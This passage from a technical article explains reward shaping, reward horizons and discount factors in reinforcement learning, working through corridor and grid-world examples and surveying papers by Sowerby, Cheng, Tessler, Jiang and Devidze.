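The results fall in the order the theory predicts, but the experiment changed the size of the reward as well as the delay. Because the agent received the average over each interval instead of the sum, the total shaping reward was only about a fifth as large when it came every 5 actions, and about a fifteenth as large when it came every 15. Some of the slowdown may come from this weaker signal. Laud and DeJong also did not measure the reward horizon. They assumed it equaled the interval, reasoning that a shaping reward this successful must be fairly accurate. Making the interval 15 times longer only about tripled the number of episodes. The exponential growth in learning time applies to a learner that tries every policy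 within its lookahead, whereas Q-learning reuses what it has learned in one state when it updates another.

### One step of lookahead

The shortest possible reward horizon is one step, and shaping can achieve it in any environment. Write V\* for the value function of the optimal policy and Q\* for its Q-values, and use V\* as the potential. The expected shaped reward for action a in state s is then

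E[ r + γV\*(s′) ] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s),

which is the advantage of a under the optimal policy. It is zero for the best action and negative for all others.

With the helpful potential from the corridor, a step right from cell 2 gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and a step left gives 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154.

| Cell | Original Q-value, right | Original Q-value, left | Shaped reward, right | Shaped reward, left | Gap before and after |
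|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.073 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.154 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.171 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0 | −0.190 | 0.190 |

The action gaps are all unchanged, but the agent now needs only one step of lookahead to detect the gap in cell 1, instead of four.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove a general version. If the highest reward available in every state is zero, the action with the highest immediate reward is always optimal. The best possible total from any state is then zero, so no future gain can justify a sacrifice now. The discount factor therefore doesn't affect the optimal policy, which is the same for discount factors of 0 and 0.9 if these rewards stay fixed. In Sowerby and colleagues' terms, the reward has a subjective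 discount of zero.

When outcomes are random, the shaped reward equals the advantage only on average, so a good action that happens to lead to a bad state still earns a low reward. The agent has to average over several tries, and it needs more of them when the gap is smaller relative to the noise.

Knox and colleagues reached this result while studying learning from human preferences, where people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward. If people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best decisions, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues tested Q-learning agents in 100 small environments, using 100,000 computer-generated preferences. The agents learned fastest from the exact advantage, more slowly from the fitted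 approximation and most slowly from the original reward.

Approximation can make such a reward unfaithful, however. Any potential preserves the optimal policies, even one with errors, but an error in the fitted advantage can change them. Suppose that the corridor agent receives 0.25 for stepping right in cell 3, where the correct number is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, it does best by pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever, because the bonus outweighs the penalty of 0.19 for stepping back. An agent that looks only one step ahead still walks to the goal. Knox and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they compared planning with the fitted function to taking the action with the highest fitted value. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which method would do better from whether the environment contained a loop with a positive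 total and whether the optimal policy was supposed to finish.

A designer who knew V\* exactly wouldn't need learning, so in practice the potential has to be a guess. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) uses the quick estimates of distance to the goal that classical planning programs use to guide their search. Even if the distance is exact, minus the distance differs slightly from V\*. Cell 1 is four steps from the goal, but with a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9 its value is −3.44, not −4, so an agent given minus the distance as its potential still has to learn the difference of 0.56. The paper therefore discounts the estimated distance before using it. In the corridor, the undiscounted distance would be good enough for one-step lookahead, because a step right from cell 1 gives a shaped reward of 0.3 and a step left gives −0.6.

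### Changing the reward and the discount factor together

A short reward horizon is of limited use to an agent that goes on planning ten steps ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an ordinary algorithm, given a shaped reward and the old discount factor, still explores as if it had to work out the distant consequences of every action. Their method, HuRL, therefore changes both. It starts from a *heuristic* h, a guess at V\*, and a number λ between 0 and 1, and trains the agent with

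new reward = r(s,a) + (1 − λ) γ E[h(s′)]

new discount factor = λγ.

Setting λ = 1 gives the original problem. With λ = 0, the agent only has to maximise its immediate reward, which now includes the guessed value of the next state. For values in between, the heuristic makes up for the future reward that the lower discount factor removes.

Suppose that h equals V\* in the corridor and λ is 0.5. The discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.45, which shortens the planning horizon from 10 steps to 1.8. A step right from cell 1 now earns an immediate reward of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.3645, and the discounted value of cell 2 adds another 0.3645. The total is 0.729, as before. All the Q-values and action gaps stay the same, but half of the discounted future value now arrives as immediate reward.

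With an imperfect heuristic there is a trade-off. Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall in the original problem is the sum of two quantities. *Regret* measures how far the agent is from solving the modified problem, and *bias* is the loss from solving the modified problem instead of the original one. Lowering λ makes the modified problem easier, so the agent can reduce its regret with less experience, but the bias grows if the heuristic is poor. When h differs from V\* by at most ε in any state, ignoring a constant offset, the bias is at most

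((1 − λγ) / (1 − γ))² ε.

For γ = 0.9, this is about 30ε at λ = 0.5 and 100ε at λ = 0. An error of 0.01 in the heuristic could therefore lower the agent's return by up to 0.3 at λ = 0.5, in a corridor where the starting cell has a value of 0.73. HuRL limits this loss by raising λ towards 1 during training, so the agent ends up training on the original problem.

A heuristic can be far from V\* and still work, as long as it orders the states well. In a chain of ten states where the best policy always goes right, Cheng and colleagues halved the discount factor without adding a heuristic, and the agent became short-sighted and stopped heading right. When they used the value function of a random policy as the heuristic, the agent found the optimal policy again. It failed to do so when they used the value function of the short-sighted policy instead. The short-sighted policy earned more from the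 starting state than the random one, but its values did not rise and fall along the chain as V\* did.

They also tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs of each. On a reaching task with a penalty of 1 for every step spent away from the goal, they built the heuristic from the distance between the robot's arm and its target. HuRL reached optimal performance much sooner than the standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, which struggled with both the original reward and ordinary shaping. On the other four tasks, they fitted the heuristic to recordings of earlier policies. HuRL again learned faster, though the gain was small on one task and the agents may have ended up with a worse final policy on another.

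Lowering the discount factor without a heuristic brought no improvement, so a short planning horizon was not enough on its own. Ordinary shaping with the same heuristic did worse than no shaping, so a better-informed reward was not enough either. The shaping result is harder to interpret because shaping also changes the scale of the values, and Cheng and colleagues say soft actor-critic is very sensitive to that scale. They tuned its learning rates before adding any shaping, and a shaped reward might have done better with learning rates tuned for it.

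### Learning a reward for a short-sighted agent

HuRL has to be given a heuristic. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) have the program learn a suitable reward while the agent trains. The true objective is the undiscounted total reward over an episode of known length, but deep learning algorithms often become unstable when the discount factor is close to 1. Lowering the discount factor can change which policy is best. In one of their examples, going left earns 0.5 twice, while going right earns 0 and then 2. Going right has the higher total, but an agent with a discount factor below 1/3 prefers left.

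For any discount factor γ above 0, there is a replacement reward under which the discounted totals rank all courses of action as the true totals do. The proof divides the reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discount exactly. This is useless in practice because the agent faces the same long-range problem as before. With γ = 0.9, the reward at step 100 is multiplied by about 38,000. The proof doesn't show that any suitable reward is easier to learn from.

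With a discount factor of 0, some tasks have no reward function that ranks every complete course of action correctly. Tessler and Mannor give the example of an agent that can either take a safe option worth 1 or enter a state where it can gain 2 or lose 1. The two risky courses begin with the same step, so an agent that counts only that step must rank them equally, although the safe option belongs between them. This is consistent with the one-step result for the corridor, because using the optimal advantage as the reward still lets such an agent choose the best action in every state, even though the first reward alone cannot rank every complete course of action.

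Tessler and Mannor's method learns the replacement reward by sampling pieces of past episodes, comparing them by the true reward that followed, and adjusting the new reward until its discounted totals put them in the same order. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with episodes of 1,000 steps. The ordinary agent did best at a discount factor of about 0.99, where the learned reward raised its average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400. This 6 per cent gain is modest evidence, because there were only five runs per setting. They also report improvements at lower discount factors, but those results varied more from run to run because a suitable reward is harder to learn when the planning horizon is shorter. The method also takes considerably more computing time, although a finished reward can be reused to train later agents.

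### Short planning horizons and scarce data

A short planning horizon can also help when the agent has limited data. Suppose an agent estimates its environment from a fixed set of observations and then computes the best policy for that estimate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that the agent can do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one used to score it.

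They explain this as overfitting, where a learner with too many options fits the noise in its data. For a given reward function, the discount factor limits which policies could be optimal under any possible transitions. At a discount factor of 0 there is only one, provided that no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward. The number grows with the discount factor, and near 1 the set includes almost every policy. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A lower discount factor leaves fewer candidates, so the agent is less likely to pick one that only looks good because of sampling error.

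Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. Short-sightedness costs at most

R (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)),

where R is the largest possible reward, γ₀ is the true discount factor and γ is the one used for planning. The cost of overfitting grows with γ and shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of observations. The bound is too loose to use for choosing a number. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, short-sightedness alone contributes 90R, and no policy can be worth more than 100R. But it correctly predicts that an intermediate γ does best and that this γ rises as data accumulate.

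Jiang and colleagues confirmed both predictions in 1,000 random environments with ten states and a true discount factor of 0.99. With 5 to 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps each, the best planning discount factor averaged about 0.4 to 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. These environments suited short-sighted agents because every action in every state had its own reward. In the corridor with a reward only at the goal, an agent in cell 1 that plans three steps ahead cannot tell which move is better, however much data it has.

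How much an agent loses by planning only a few steps ahead therefore depends on the reward function. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify several properties that limit this loss when the agent's model is accurate, and some of them depend on the reward alone. If the reward is the optimal advantage, the agent loses nothing. A designer who shortens the reward horizon thus lets the agent plan over a short horizon, and avoid overfitting, without making worse decisions.

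The same trade-off arises when an algorithm has to infer the reward from an expert's behaviour. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose the discount factor along with the reward. (The horizon in their title is the planning horizon, not Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan's measure of difficulty.) On four kinds of grid task with a true discount factor of 0.99, they counted the states in which the learned policy and the expert chose different actions. A lower discount factor gave fewer errors on all four, with both algorithms they tested. As the amount of data increased, the best discount factor started high, fell sharply and then rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations, a long planning horizon helps by extending the expert's choices to nearby states missing from the demonstrations.

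More data does not always make long horizons manageable. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents on up to a billion recorded steps from four difficult simulated robot tasks. None of the four standard methods they tested solved every task, and all four methods failed completely on the hardest one. Using larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, did not fix the problem. They suspected that errors build up when an agent corrects each estimate using its own estimate for the next state, as Q-learning does.

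Park and colleagues isolated this effect with a combination lock, a chain of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared standard DQN with a version that adds up 64 actual rewards before it relies on its own estimate. As the chain grew from 256 to 4,096 states, standard DQN's performance fell faster. Both versions were learning the same optimal Q-values and so faced the same action gaps. This makes the result unusually clean evidence that distance itself slows learning. However, Park and colleagues changed the learner and did not test whether a reward function with a shorter reward horizon would help as much.

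Shortening the horizon without changing the reward is also risky. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when an agent learns from fixed recordings, cutting them into short segments can destroy information that no algorithm can recover. In the corridor, for example, every three-step segment that starts in cell 1 has a total of zero under the goal reward, so the totals alone can't show which way to go. With V\* as the potential, comparing the rewards for a single step in each direction is enough to show it.

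## A linear programme that designs for a wide gap and a short horizon

A designer who wants both a wide action gap and a short horizon can treat reward design as an optimisation problem. Sowerby and colleagues do this with a *linear programme*, a problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns, which here are the rewards. Standard software solves such problems exactly.

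The approach comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell chose among them in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) by maximising the difference in quality between the best and next-best actions while limiting the size of the rewards. Sowerby and colleagues use nearly the same objective, but their aim is to make the behaviour quick to learn, and they add a second set of constraints for the horizon.

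### The subjective discount

Q-learning converges faster with a lower discount factor γ, but Sowerby and colleagues treat γ as part of the environment, so the designer can't lower it. They instead define the *subjective discount* of a reward function as the smallest discount factor γ̃ such that the target policy is optimal at every value from γ̃ to γ. The learning agent never uses γ̃.

The words "at every value" matter because a policy can stop being optimal and become optimal again as the discount factor falls. Suppose one action leads to rewards of 0.21, 0 and 1 over three steps, and another leads to 0, 1 and 0. The first action is better at a discount factor of 0.9 (1.02 against 0.9) and at 0.2 (0.25 against 0.2), but the second is better at 0.5 (0.5 against 0.46). If the target policy takes the first action, the subjective discount is just above 0.7.

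Sowerby and colleagues find the subjective discount by binary search. They solve the problem at a discount factor halfway between 0 and γ and check whether the optimal policy matches the target. If it does, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. Ten checks narrow a range of 0.95 to less than 0.001. Because the search checks only single values, it can miss a failure between them, as it would in the example if it checked only 0.2 and 0.9. The reported subjective discount would then be too low, but the reward would still be faithful, since the agent learns at γ.

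### Writing the programme

Sowerby and colleagues base each reward on the agent's current state. They describe states by features, such as "ordinary cell", "goal" or "lava", and give each feature a reward. The value of following a known policy is then a sum of those rewards, each weighted by the expected discounted number of times the agent meets that feature.

In the five-cell corridor, let x be the reward for an ordinary cell and y the reward for the goal. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that walks right from cell 1 gets a discounted return of 3.439x + 0.656y. If it first walks into the wall for one step, its return is 4.095x + 0.590y. The action gap in cell 1 is the difference, −0.656x + 0.066y. Requiring this gap to be at least some number δ gives a linear constraint on x and y.

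The general programme has one such constraint for every wrong action in every state. Let D(s,i) be the weight of feature i when the agent starts in state s and follows the target policy, and Dₐ(s,i) its weight when the agent takes action a first and follows the target policy afterwards. D̃ and D̃ₐ are the same weights computed with γ̃ in place of γ. The programme chooses δ and the rewards R(i) to make δ as large as possible, subject to

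Σ D(s,i) R(i) ≥ Σ Dₐ(s,i) R(i) + δ

Σ D̃(s,i) R(i) ≥ Σ D̃ₐ(s,i) R(i) + δ

−1 ≤ R(i) ≤ 1.

The sums run over the features, and the first two lines apply to every state s and every action a except the target action. The target action therefore has to beat every alternative by at least δ at both discount factors. Without the limits on R(i), a designer could make δ as large as they liked by scaling up the rewards.

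A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the constraints with δ = 0. If the best δ is zero, no reward built from these features makes the target action strictly better in every state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) uses a related linear programme to find rewards that put policies in a desired order. The programme requires a minimum difference between policies, which rules out the all-zero reward. The procedure returns a reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does.

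In the corridor, the narrowest gap is always in cell 1, where it equals γ⁴((1 − γ)y − x). The best choice is therefore x = −1 and y = 1, whatever the two discount factors are. This gives a gap of 0.72 at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.094 at 0.5 and 0.014 at 0.3. Since δ can't exceed the smaller of the two gaps, a lower γ̃ means a lower δ. Sowerby and colleagues list this trade-off on their conference poster. To stop the gap from shrinking to nothing, they require δ to be at least 0.01 and use binary search to look for the lowest γ̃ that satisfies this. In the corridor, that γ̃ is about 0.28.

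When rewards depend only on the current state, the subjective discount γ̃ also can't be zero. With a discount of zero, an agent counts only its current reward, which is the same whatever it does next, so all its actions tie. More generally, with rewards between −1 and 1, no action gap at γ̃ can exceed 2γ̃/(1 − γ̃), so a gap of 0.01 needs a γ̃ of at least about 0.005. This limit doesn't apply to the earlier reward of −1 for every step left, because that reward depends on the action.

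### The grid world

Sowerby and colleagues first studied a small grid world from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The agent tries to reach a goal while avoiding lava. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1.

To see how much correct reward functions differ, Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million at random, giving every state its own reward between −1 and 1. Only 5,000, or one in 2,000, made the target policy optimal. They ran Q-learning with these for 10,000 steps and counted the steps on which the agent preferred the target action, averaging over 1,000 runs. The counts varied widely. Rewards with a low subjective discount tended to produce faster learning, although the relationship was loose. This is a correlation, and those rewards may have had other advantages, such as wider action gaps.

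The lowest subjective discounts in the random sample were around 0.55. The linear programme reduced the subjective discount to effectively zero, even though it had only three numbers to set.

| | Each step | Goal | Lava | Correct actions in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −0.04 | 1 | −1 | 83,666 |
| Designed reward | −0.0223 | 0.6119 | −1 | 88,364 |
| Designed reward, rescaled | −0.036 | 1 | −1.63 | (same reward) |

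The counts are averages over 100 runs. The designed reward cut wrong preferences by 29 per cent, from 16,334 to 11,636. The last row divides the designed reward by 0.6119, which makes no difference to Q-learning if the Q-table starts at zero. After this rescaling, the step penalty and goal reward are nearly the same as in the original, and the main change is that the lava penalty is 1.6 times as large. A designer might have found that improvement by trying a few lava penalties.

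Sowerby and colleagues then ran the programme for values of γ̃ between 0 and 1 and trained agents on each resulting reward, averaging over 5,000 runs. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not at the lowest one. They suggest this is the regularisation effect that Jiang and colleagues found when agents with little data planned with a lower discount factor.

That explanation doesn't fit the experiment very well, because these Q-learning agents all used the environment's own discount factor of 0.95. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove that for several temporal-difference methods, the family Q-learning belongs to, a lower discount factor is equivalent to adding a regularisation term to the error that the algorithm minimises. But here too, the learners themselves use the lower discount factor. And when Jiang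 and colleagues count the policies that could be optimal at each discount factor, they hold the reward fixed while the transitions vary. They note that every policy could be optimal at every discount factor if the reward could vary with the transitions, as it does in the linear programme.

The trade-off between γ̃ and δ is a simpler explanation. When γ̃ is very low, the gap at γ̃ is tiny and determines δ. The programme then gains nothing by widening the gap at 0.95, the discount factor the agent learns with, beyond that tiny gap. When γ̃ is close to 0.95, the second set of constraints does little to shorten the horizon. The best value would then lie in between, even without any regularisation. Sowerby and colleagues didn't test one explanation against the other.

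### The 60-state chain

The second environment is the 60-state chain, a longer version of the corridor with a discount factor of 0.95. Sowerby and colleagues used it to compare simple rewards with designed ones.

| Reward function | Narrowest gap at 0.95 | Reported subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 | none |
| −1 for every step | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| Both | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |
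| Both, with equal subgoal rewards | about 0.004 | 0.9510 |
| Both, with rising subgoal rewards | at least 0.01 | 0.8232 |
| A separate reward in every state | at least 0.01 | 0.2128 |

The subjective discounts in this table depend on the minimum gap of 0.01. Under the original definition, the goal reward and the step penalty would be indistinguishable, because both make walking right optimal at every discount factor γ above zero. The table reports the discount factor at which the narrowest gap reaches 0.01. With the step penalty, that gap is in the leftmost state and equals γ⁵⁹, which is 0.0485 at γ = 0.95 and falls to 0.01 at γ = 0.9249. With the goal reward, the gap is (1 − γ)γ⁵⁹, which never exceeds about 0.006, so the goal reward has no subjective discount by this standard.

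The minimum gap also makes the measure depend on the units of reward. Halving the step penalty would raise the reported subjective discount to 0.936, although Q-learning that starts from a table of zeros would make exactly the same moves.

The first design advice is to penalise steps. The agent learned about equally fast with the step penalty and the combined reward, and much faster with either than with the goal reward, mostly because of how these two rewards direct its early search. The subjective discounts predict this order, but the action gaps also predict it.

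### Subgoals and dense rewards

The second piece of advice is to reward subgoals, and to give larger rewards to those closer to the goal. Sowerby and colleagues made every third state a subgoal, 19 in all. In one version, the goal was worth 1, each subgoal −0.7 and every other state −1, so reaching a subgoal was only slightly better than being elsewhere.

The subjective discount of this reward, 0.9510, is higher than the environment's discount factor of 0.95. The original definition doesn't allow this, because it considers only values up to 0.95. It means that the narrowest gap at the environment's discount factor is below the required 0.01. Walking to the goal is still optimal at 0.95, but only just. An agent with a discount factor of 0.949 would do better to pace back and forth next to a subgoal forever, because pacing reaches a subgoal every two steps and walking reaches one only every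 three. Pacing is also better at 0.95 if the subgoals are worth −0.68 instead of −0.7.

Agents learned more slowly with these equal subgoal rewards than with the combined reward and no subgoals. The linear programme chose subgoal rewards that rise along the chain, and agents learned significantly faster with these than with equal rewards. Rising rewards counteract discounting and give the agent a reason to move on, because each subgoal is worth more than the one before.

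The third recommendation is to use *dense rewards*, but only if they are carefully designed. Dense rewards give the agent a signal in every state. When the programme could set a separate reward for each of the 60 states, it found a jagged sequence with a subjective discount of only 0.2128. Sowerby and colleagues explain that the jagged shape allows the largest possible increases from state to state within the range −1 to 1.

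The five-cell corridor shows why the increases can be uneven. An agent in cell 3 chooses between cells 2 and 4, so cell 4 must be worth more than cell 2, but cells 2 and 3 can be worth the same. With rewards of −1, −0.5, −0.5, 0 and 1 in the five cells, the narrowest gap at a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.62, slightly less than the 0.72 from the best reward with only two features. But every gap stays above 0.01 down to a discount factor of 0.02, compared with 0.28 for the two-feature reward.

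In the chain, the programme's intermediate rewards were all negative, so that the agent would not prefer collecting them to reaching the goal.

Sowerby and colleagues also tried a second dense reward, which they selected for its near-zero action gap. Agents learned much more slowly from it than from the designed one, even though both rewards gave feedback in every state.

Later research on other tasks supports intermediate rewards, with some reservations. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) supported their theory with experiments in small grid worlds, using both Q-learning and deep reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared rewards for language models that plan trips. Rewarding only complete success was competitive but never best for any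 size of model. The densest reward gave the best trip-planning results for a model with 7 billion parameters. However, it left the model's average accuracy on other kinds of task well below its level before reinforcement learning, a drop that can't be detected by counting correct actions in a single environment.

### Separating the gap from the horizon

None of these experiments changes the horizon while holding the gap fixed. On the chain, the subjective discount is the point at which the gap gets too narrow, so the two measures are necessarily related. In the grid world, lowering γ̃ also limits how wide a gap the programme can guarantee. The designed rewards may have a further advantage on the chain. Under the combined reward, gaps range from 0.05 at the left end to about 1.9 beside the goal, and a programme that raises the narrowest gap probably also makes the gaps more even. Van Seijen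 and colleagues suspected that uneven gaps were the real obstacle to learning at low discount factors.

A cleaner comparison would use the corridor's goal reward with and without the helpful shaping, since the shaping leaves the action gaps unchanged but lowers the subjective discount to zero. The linear programme can't produce the shaped reward, because the shaping depends on the move and the programme assigns rewards only to states. Shaping also changes how far off the agent's starting estimates are, so the two cases would still differ in more than the subjective discount.

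The choice of learner is a smaller concern. Sowerby and colleagues report that preliminary results with R-max, which builds a model of its environment, suggest their findings are not specific to Q-learning, but they give no figures.

### Beyond small tables

The programme is easy to solve for the 60-state chain, which has only about 120 constraints on the action gaps. In most real problems, writing down the constraints is harder, because calculating the weights D and Dₐ requires the target policy in every state and the probability of every transition. A designer who has both already knows what the agent is supposed to learn. The programme is therefore most useful for studying what good rewards look like in small problems and drawing general advice from them, as Sowerby and colleagues do. There appears to be no published test of the programme with deep reinforcement learning.

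*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) also fits one reward function at several discount factors, but each discount factor belongs to a different expert, and the experts may behave differently. The linear programme requires the same behaviour at both of its discount factors. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers an approach for larger problems, in which language models write candidate reward functions and training results are used to choose which to keep.

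Sowerby and Littman also co-wrote a follow-up, *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2024), whose method needs neither the target policy nor the transition probabilities. The designer specifies only which states are desirable and which are not. In this paper, better policies reach good states sooner and more reliably and avoid bad states for longer. The rewards come in tiers whose structure doesn't depend on the environment, and *Tiered Reward* proves that the resulting policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better by this standard. Agents learned quickly from these rewards in experiments on several environments. The designer gives up control over the exact policy, since several policies can be Pareto-optimal in the same environment.

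## The case for fitting the reward to what the learner can use now

Sowerby and colleagues' linear programme produces a single reward function, which every learner uses throughout training. But learners start with different policies and change them as they train. A large penalty for lava is much more useful to an agent that keeps falling in than to one that already avoids it. Some researchers therefore treat a reward function's informativeness as depending on the learner and its stage of training. A teacher who knows the learner's current policy can then pick the reward that will improve it most.

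Rati Devidze and several co-authors developed the most detailed version of this view. They first used a measure that does not depend on the learner's policy, and later replaced it with one that takes the policy into account.

### Scoring a reward at several planning depths

In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues wanted rewards that teach quickly and that people can read and check. One intended use is educational games, where the learner is a person.

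Let Q_h(s,a) be the expected discounted reward over the current step and the next h steps, if the agent takes action a and then follows the target policy π. The h-step gap of a wrong action is

δ_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,π(s)) − Q_h(s,a).

At h = 0 it compares immediate rewards only. With no limit on h it is the full difference in Q-values. Write D(s,a) for that full difference under the original reward. The informativeness of a new reward is then

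I = −Σ max(0, D(s,a) − δ_h(s,a)),

where the sum runs over all states, all wrong actions and the depths h = 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A reward is marked down whenever the right action leads by less at some depth than it does in the long run under the original reward. A bigger lead earns no extra credit, so the best possible score is zero.

In the five-cell corridor, only the shallowest depth makes a difference, because an agent that looks four steps beyond the current one can already see the goal from every cell.

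| Reward function | Informativeness (2021) |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | −0.23 |
| −1 for every step | −0.40 |
| Goal reward plus helpful shaping | 0 |
| Goal reward plus misleading shaping | −3.55 |
| −1 for every step left | 0 |

The measure distinguishes helpful shaping from misleading shaping, which the action gap could not do. Like the reward horizon, however, it ranks the step penalty below the goal reward and does not account for how the penalty helps an agent search.

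Shaping with the optimal value function always gets the top score, but it gives nearly every state a reward. Devidze and colleagues therefore add a budget that allows rewards in at most B states besides the goal. Once those states are fixed, finding the most informative reward is a concave problem with linear constraints, which standard software can solve. Choosing the states is harder. In a grid of 49 cells with one goal, there are about 1.7 million ways to pick five of the other cells. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the state that raises the score most, so it solves only 230 concave problems here. They prove that, under some technical conditions, this method achieves a guaranteed fraction of the best possible score.

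They tested the method with a Q-learning agent on a four-room grid, where the only original reward was 10 for one action in the goal cell, and averaged the results over 40 runs. When they placed rewards by hand at five important cells, giving +1 for the right action and −1 for the others, the agent learned a suboptimal policy. Letting the algorithm choose the reward values for those cells fixed this. When the algorithm instead picked three cells itself, the agent did about as well as it had with the algorithm's values at the original five.

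In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key at one end of a line and carry it to a goal at the other. It learned nothing useful from the original reward function but learned quickly from a designed one with a budget of five, which gave a large reward for picking up the key.

### Looking one update ahead

The 2021 reward is still the same for every learner. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) let the teacher choose a new reward at intervals during training, based on the learner's current policy. This is a two-level problem. The learner updates its policy using the given reward at the lower level, and the teacher looks for the reward whose update leads to the best policy at the upper level. Bahrpeyma traces this set-up to Sorg and colleagues, who in 2010 treated the reward as something to optimise for an agent with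 limited abilities.

Devidze and colleagues judge which policy is best by averaging the target policy's advantages under the original reward, A(s,a), over the learner's choices in the states that the target policy visits. If the target policy is optimal, this average is zero for a learner that makes no mistakes in those states and negative for any other.

Solving the problem exactly would mean running the learner's update for every candidate reward. They avoid this by working out what happens to one simple learner, which keeps a number θ(s,a) for each action and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(θ). Suppose that it considers only immediate rewards and takes one small policy-gradient step, meaning that it shifts its numbers in the direction that increases its expected reward. Two things then determine how much the new reward R helps:

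1. The update changes θ(s,a) in proportion to how often the learner visits s, how often it takes a there, and how far R(s,a) is above the learner's average reward in s.
2. A small increase in θ(s,a) improves the policy in proportion to how often the target policy visits s, how often the learner takes a there, and how far A(s,a) is above the learner's average advantage in s.

Multiplying the two and adding up over states and actions gives the approximate improvement. Apart from a constant, it is

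I = Σ μ_T(s) μ_L(s) π(a|s)² [A(s,a) − Ā(s)] [R(s,a) − R̄(s)],

where μ_T and μ_L are the visit frequencies of the target policy and the learner, π(a|s) is the learner's probability of taking a, and the bars mark averages over the learner's own choices. The approximation assumes that the second effect stays the same throughout the update, which is reasonable if the step is small.

The teacher can now score a reward without running the learning algorithm. But the formula's squared probability comes from this kind of learner. An agent that learns Q-values changes its preferences differently, so the formula is only a rough guide for it.

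### One state, three actions

Suppose a single state has three actions with advantages 0, −1 and −3, and both visit frequencies are 1. Rewards must lie between −3 and 3. The learner is a beginner that picks each action a third of the time, so its average advantage is −1.33. An obvious reward is 3 for the best action and −3 for the other two, which gives the learner an average reward of −1.

| Action | Probability squared | Advantage above average | Reward above average | Product |
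|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.11 | 1.33 | 4 | 0.59 |
| Middle | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2 | −0.07 |
| Worst | 0.11 | −1.67 | −2 | 0.37 |

The total is 0.89. The middle action contributes a negative amount because it is better than what the beginner does on average, yet the reward discourages it. Setting its reward to 2 raises the total to 1.07.

Suppose a second learner has settled on the middle action, choosing it 70 per cent of the time, the best action 20 per cent and the worst 10 per cent.

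| Reward for best, middle and worst action | Score for the beginner | Score for the second learner |
|---|---|---|
| 3, −3, −3 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 3, 2, −3 | 1.07 | 0.15 |
| 0, −1, −3 (the advantages) | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 3, 1, −3 (the advantages, doubled and raised by 3) | 1.04 | 0.16 |

The order of the first two rewards is reversed. The beginner gains most by giving up the worst action, and the middle action is an acceptable replacement for now. The second learner has to shift away from the middle action. A teacher who kept giving the beginner rewards of 3, 2 and −3 would slow it down later, when it still had to choose between two actions whose rewards differed by only 1. The score measures only the effect of the next update, so the teacher has to keep recalculating.

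Bahrpeyma describes 2017 research by MacGlashan and colleagues showing that human trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current behaviour. The same action can therefore earn praise early in training and criticism later, which makes this feedback closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

The formula also has a less intuitive consequence. Suppose that a state has two actions, the gap between them is g, and the learner picks the right one with probability p. If the reward for the right action is higher by x, the state contributes 2p²(1 − p)²gx. At p = 0.5 that is 0.125gx, but at p = 0.9 it is only 0.016gx, and at p = 0.1 it is 0.016gx again. A learner that is nearly always wrong in some state therefore gets as little help there as one that is nearly always right. For this type of learner, that is an accurate forecast: it rarely tries the right action, so one update barely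 moves it whatever the reward. As a plan for correcting stubborn mistakes it is less convincing. (Research on reward variance in language models starts from a similar fact, that a policy learns from differences between outputs it is likely to produce.)

### Keeping the target policy optimal

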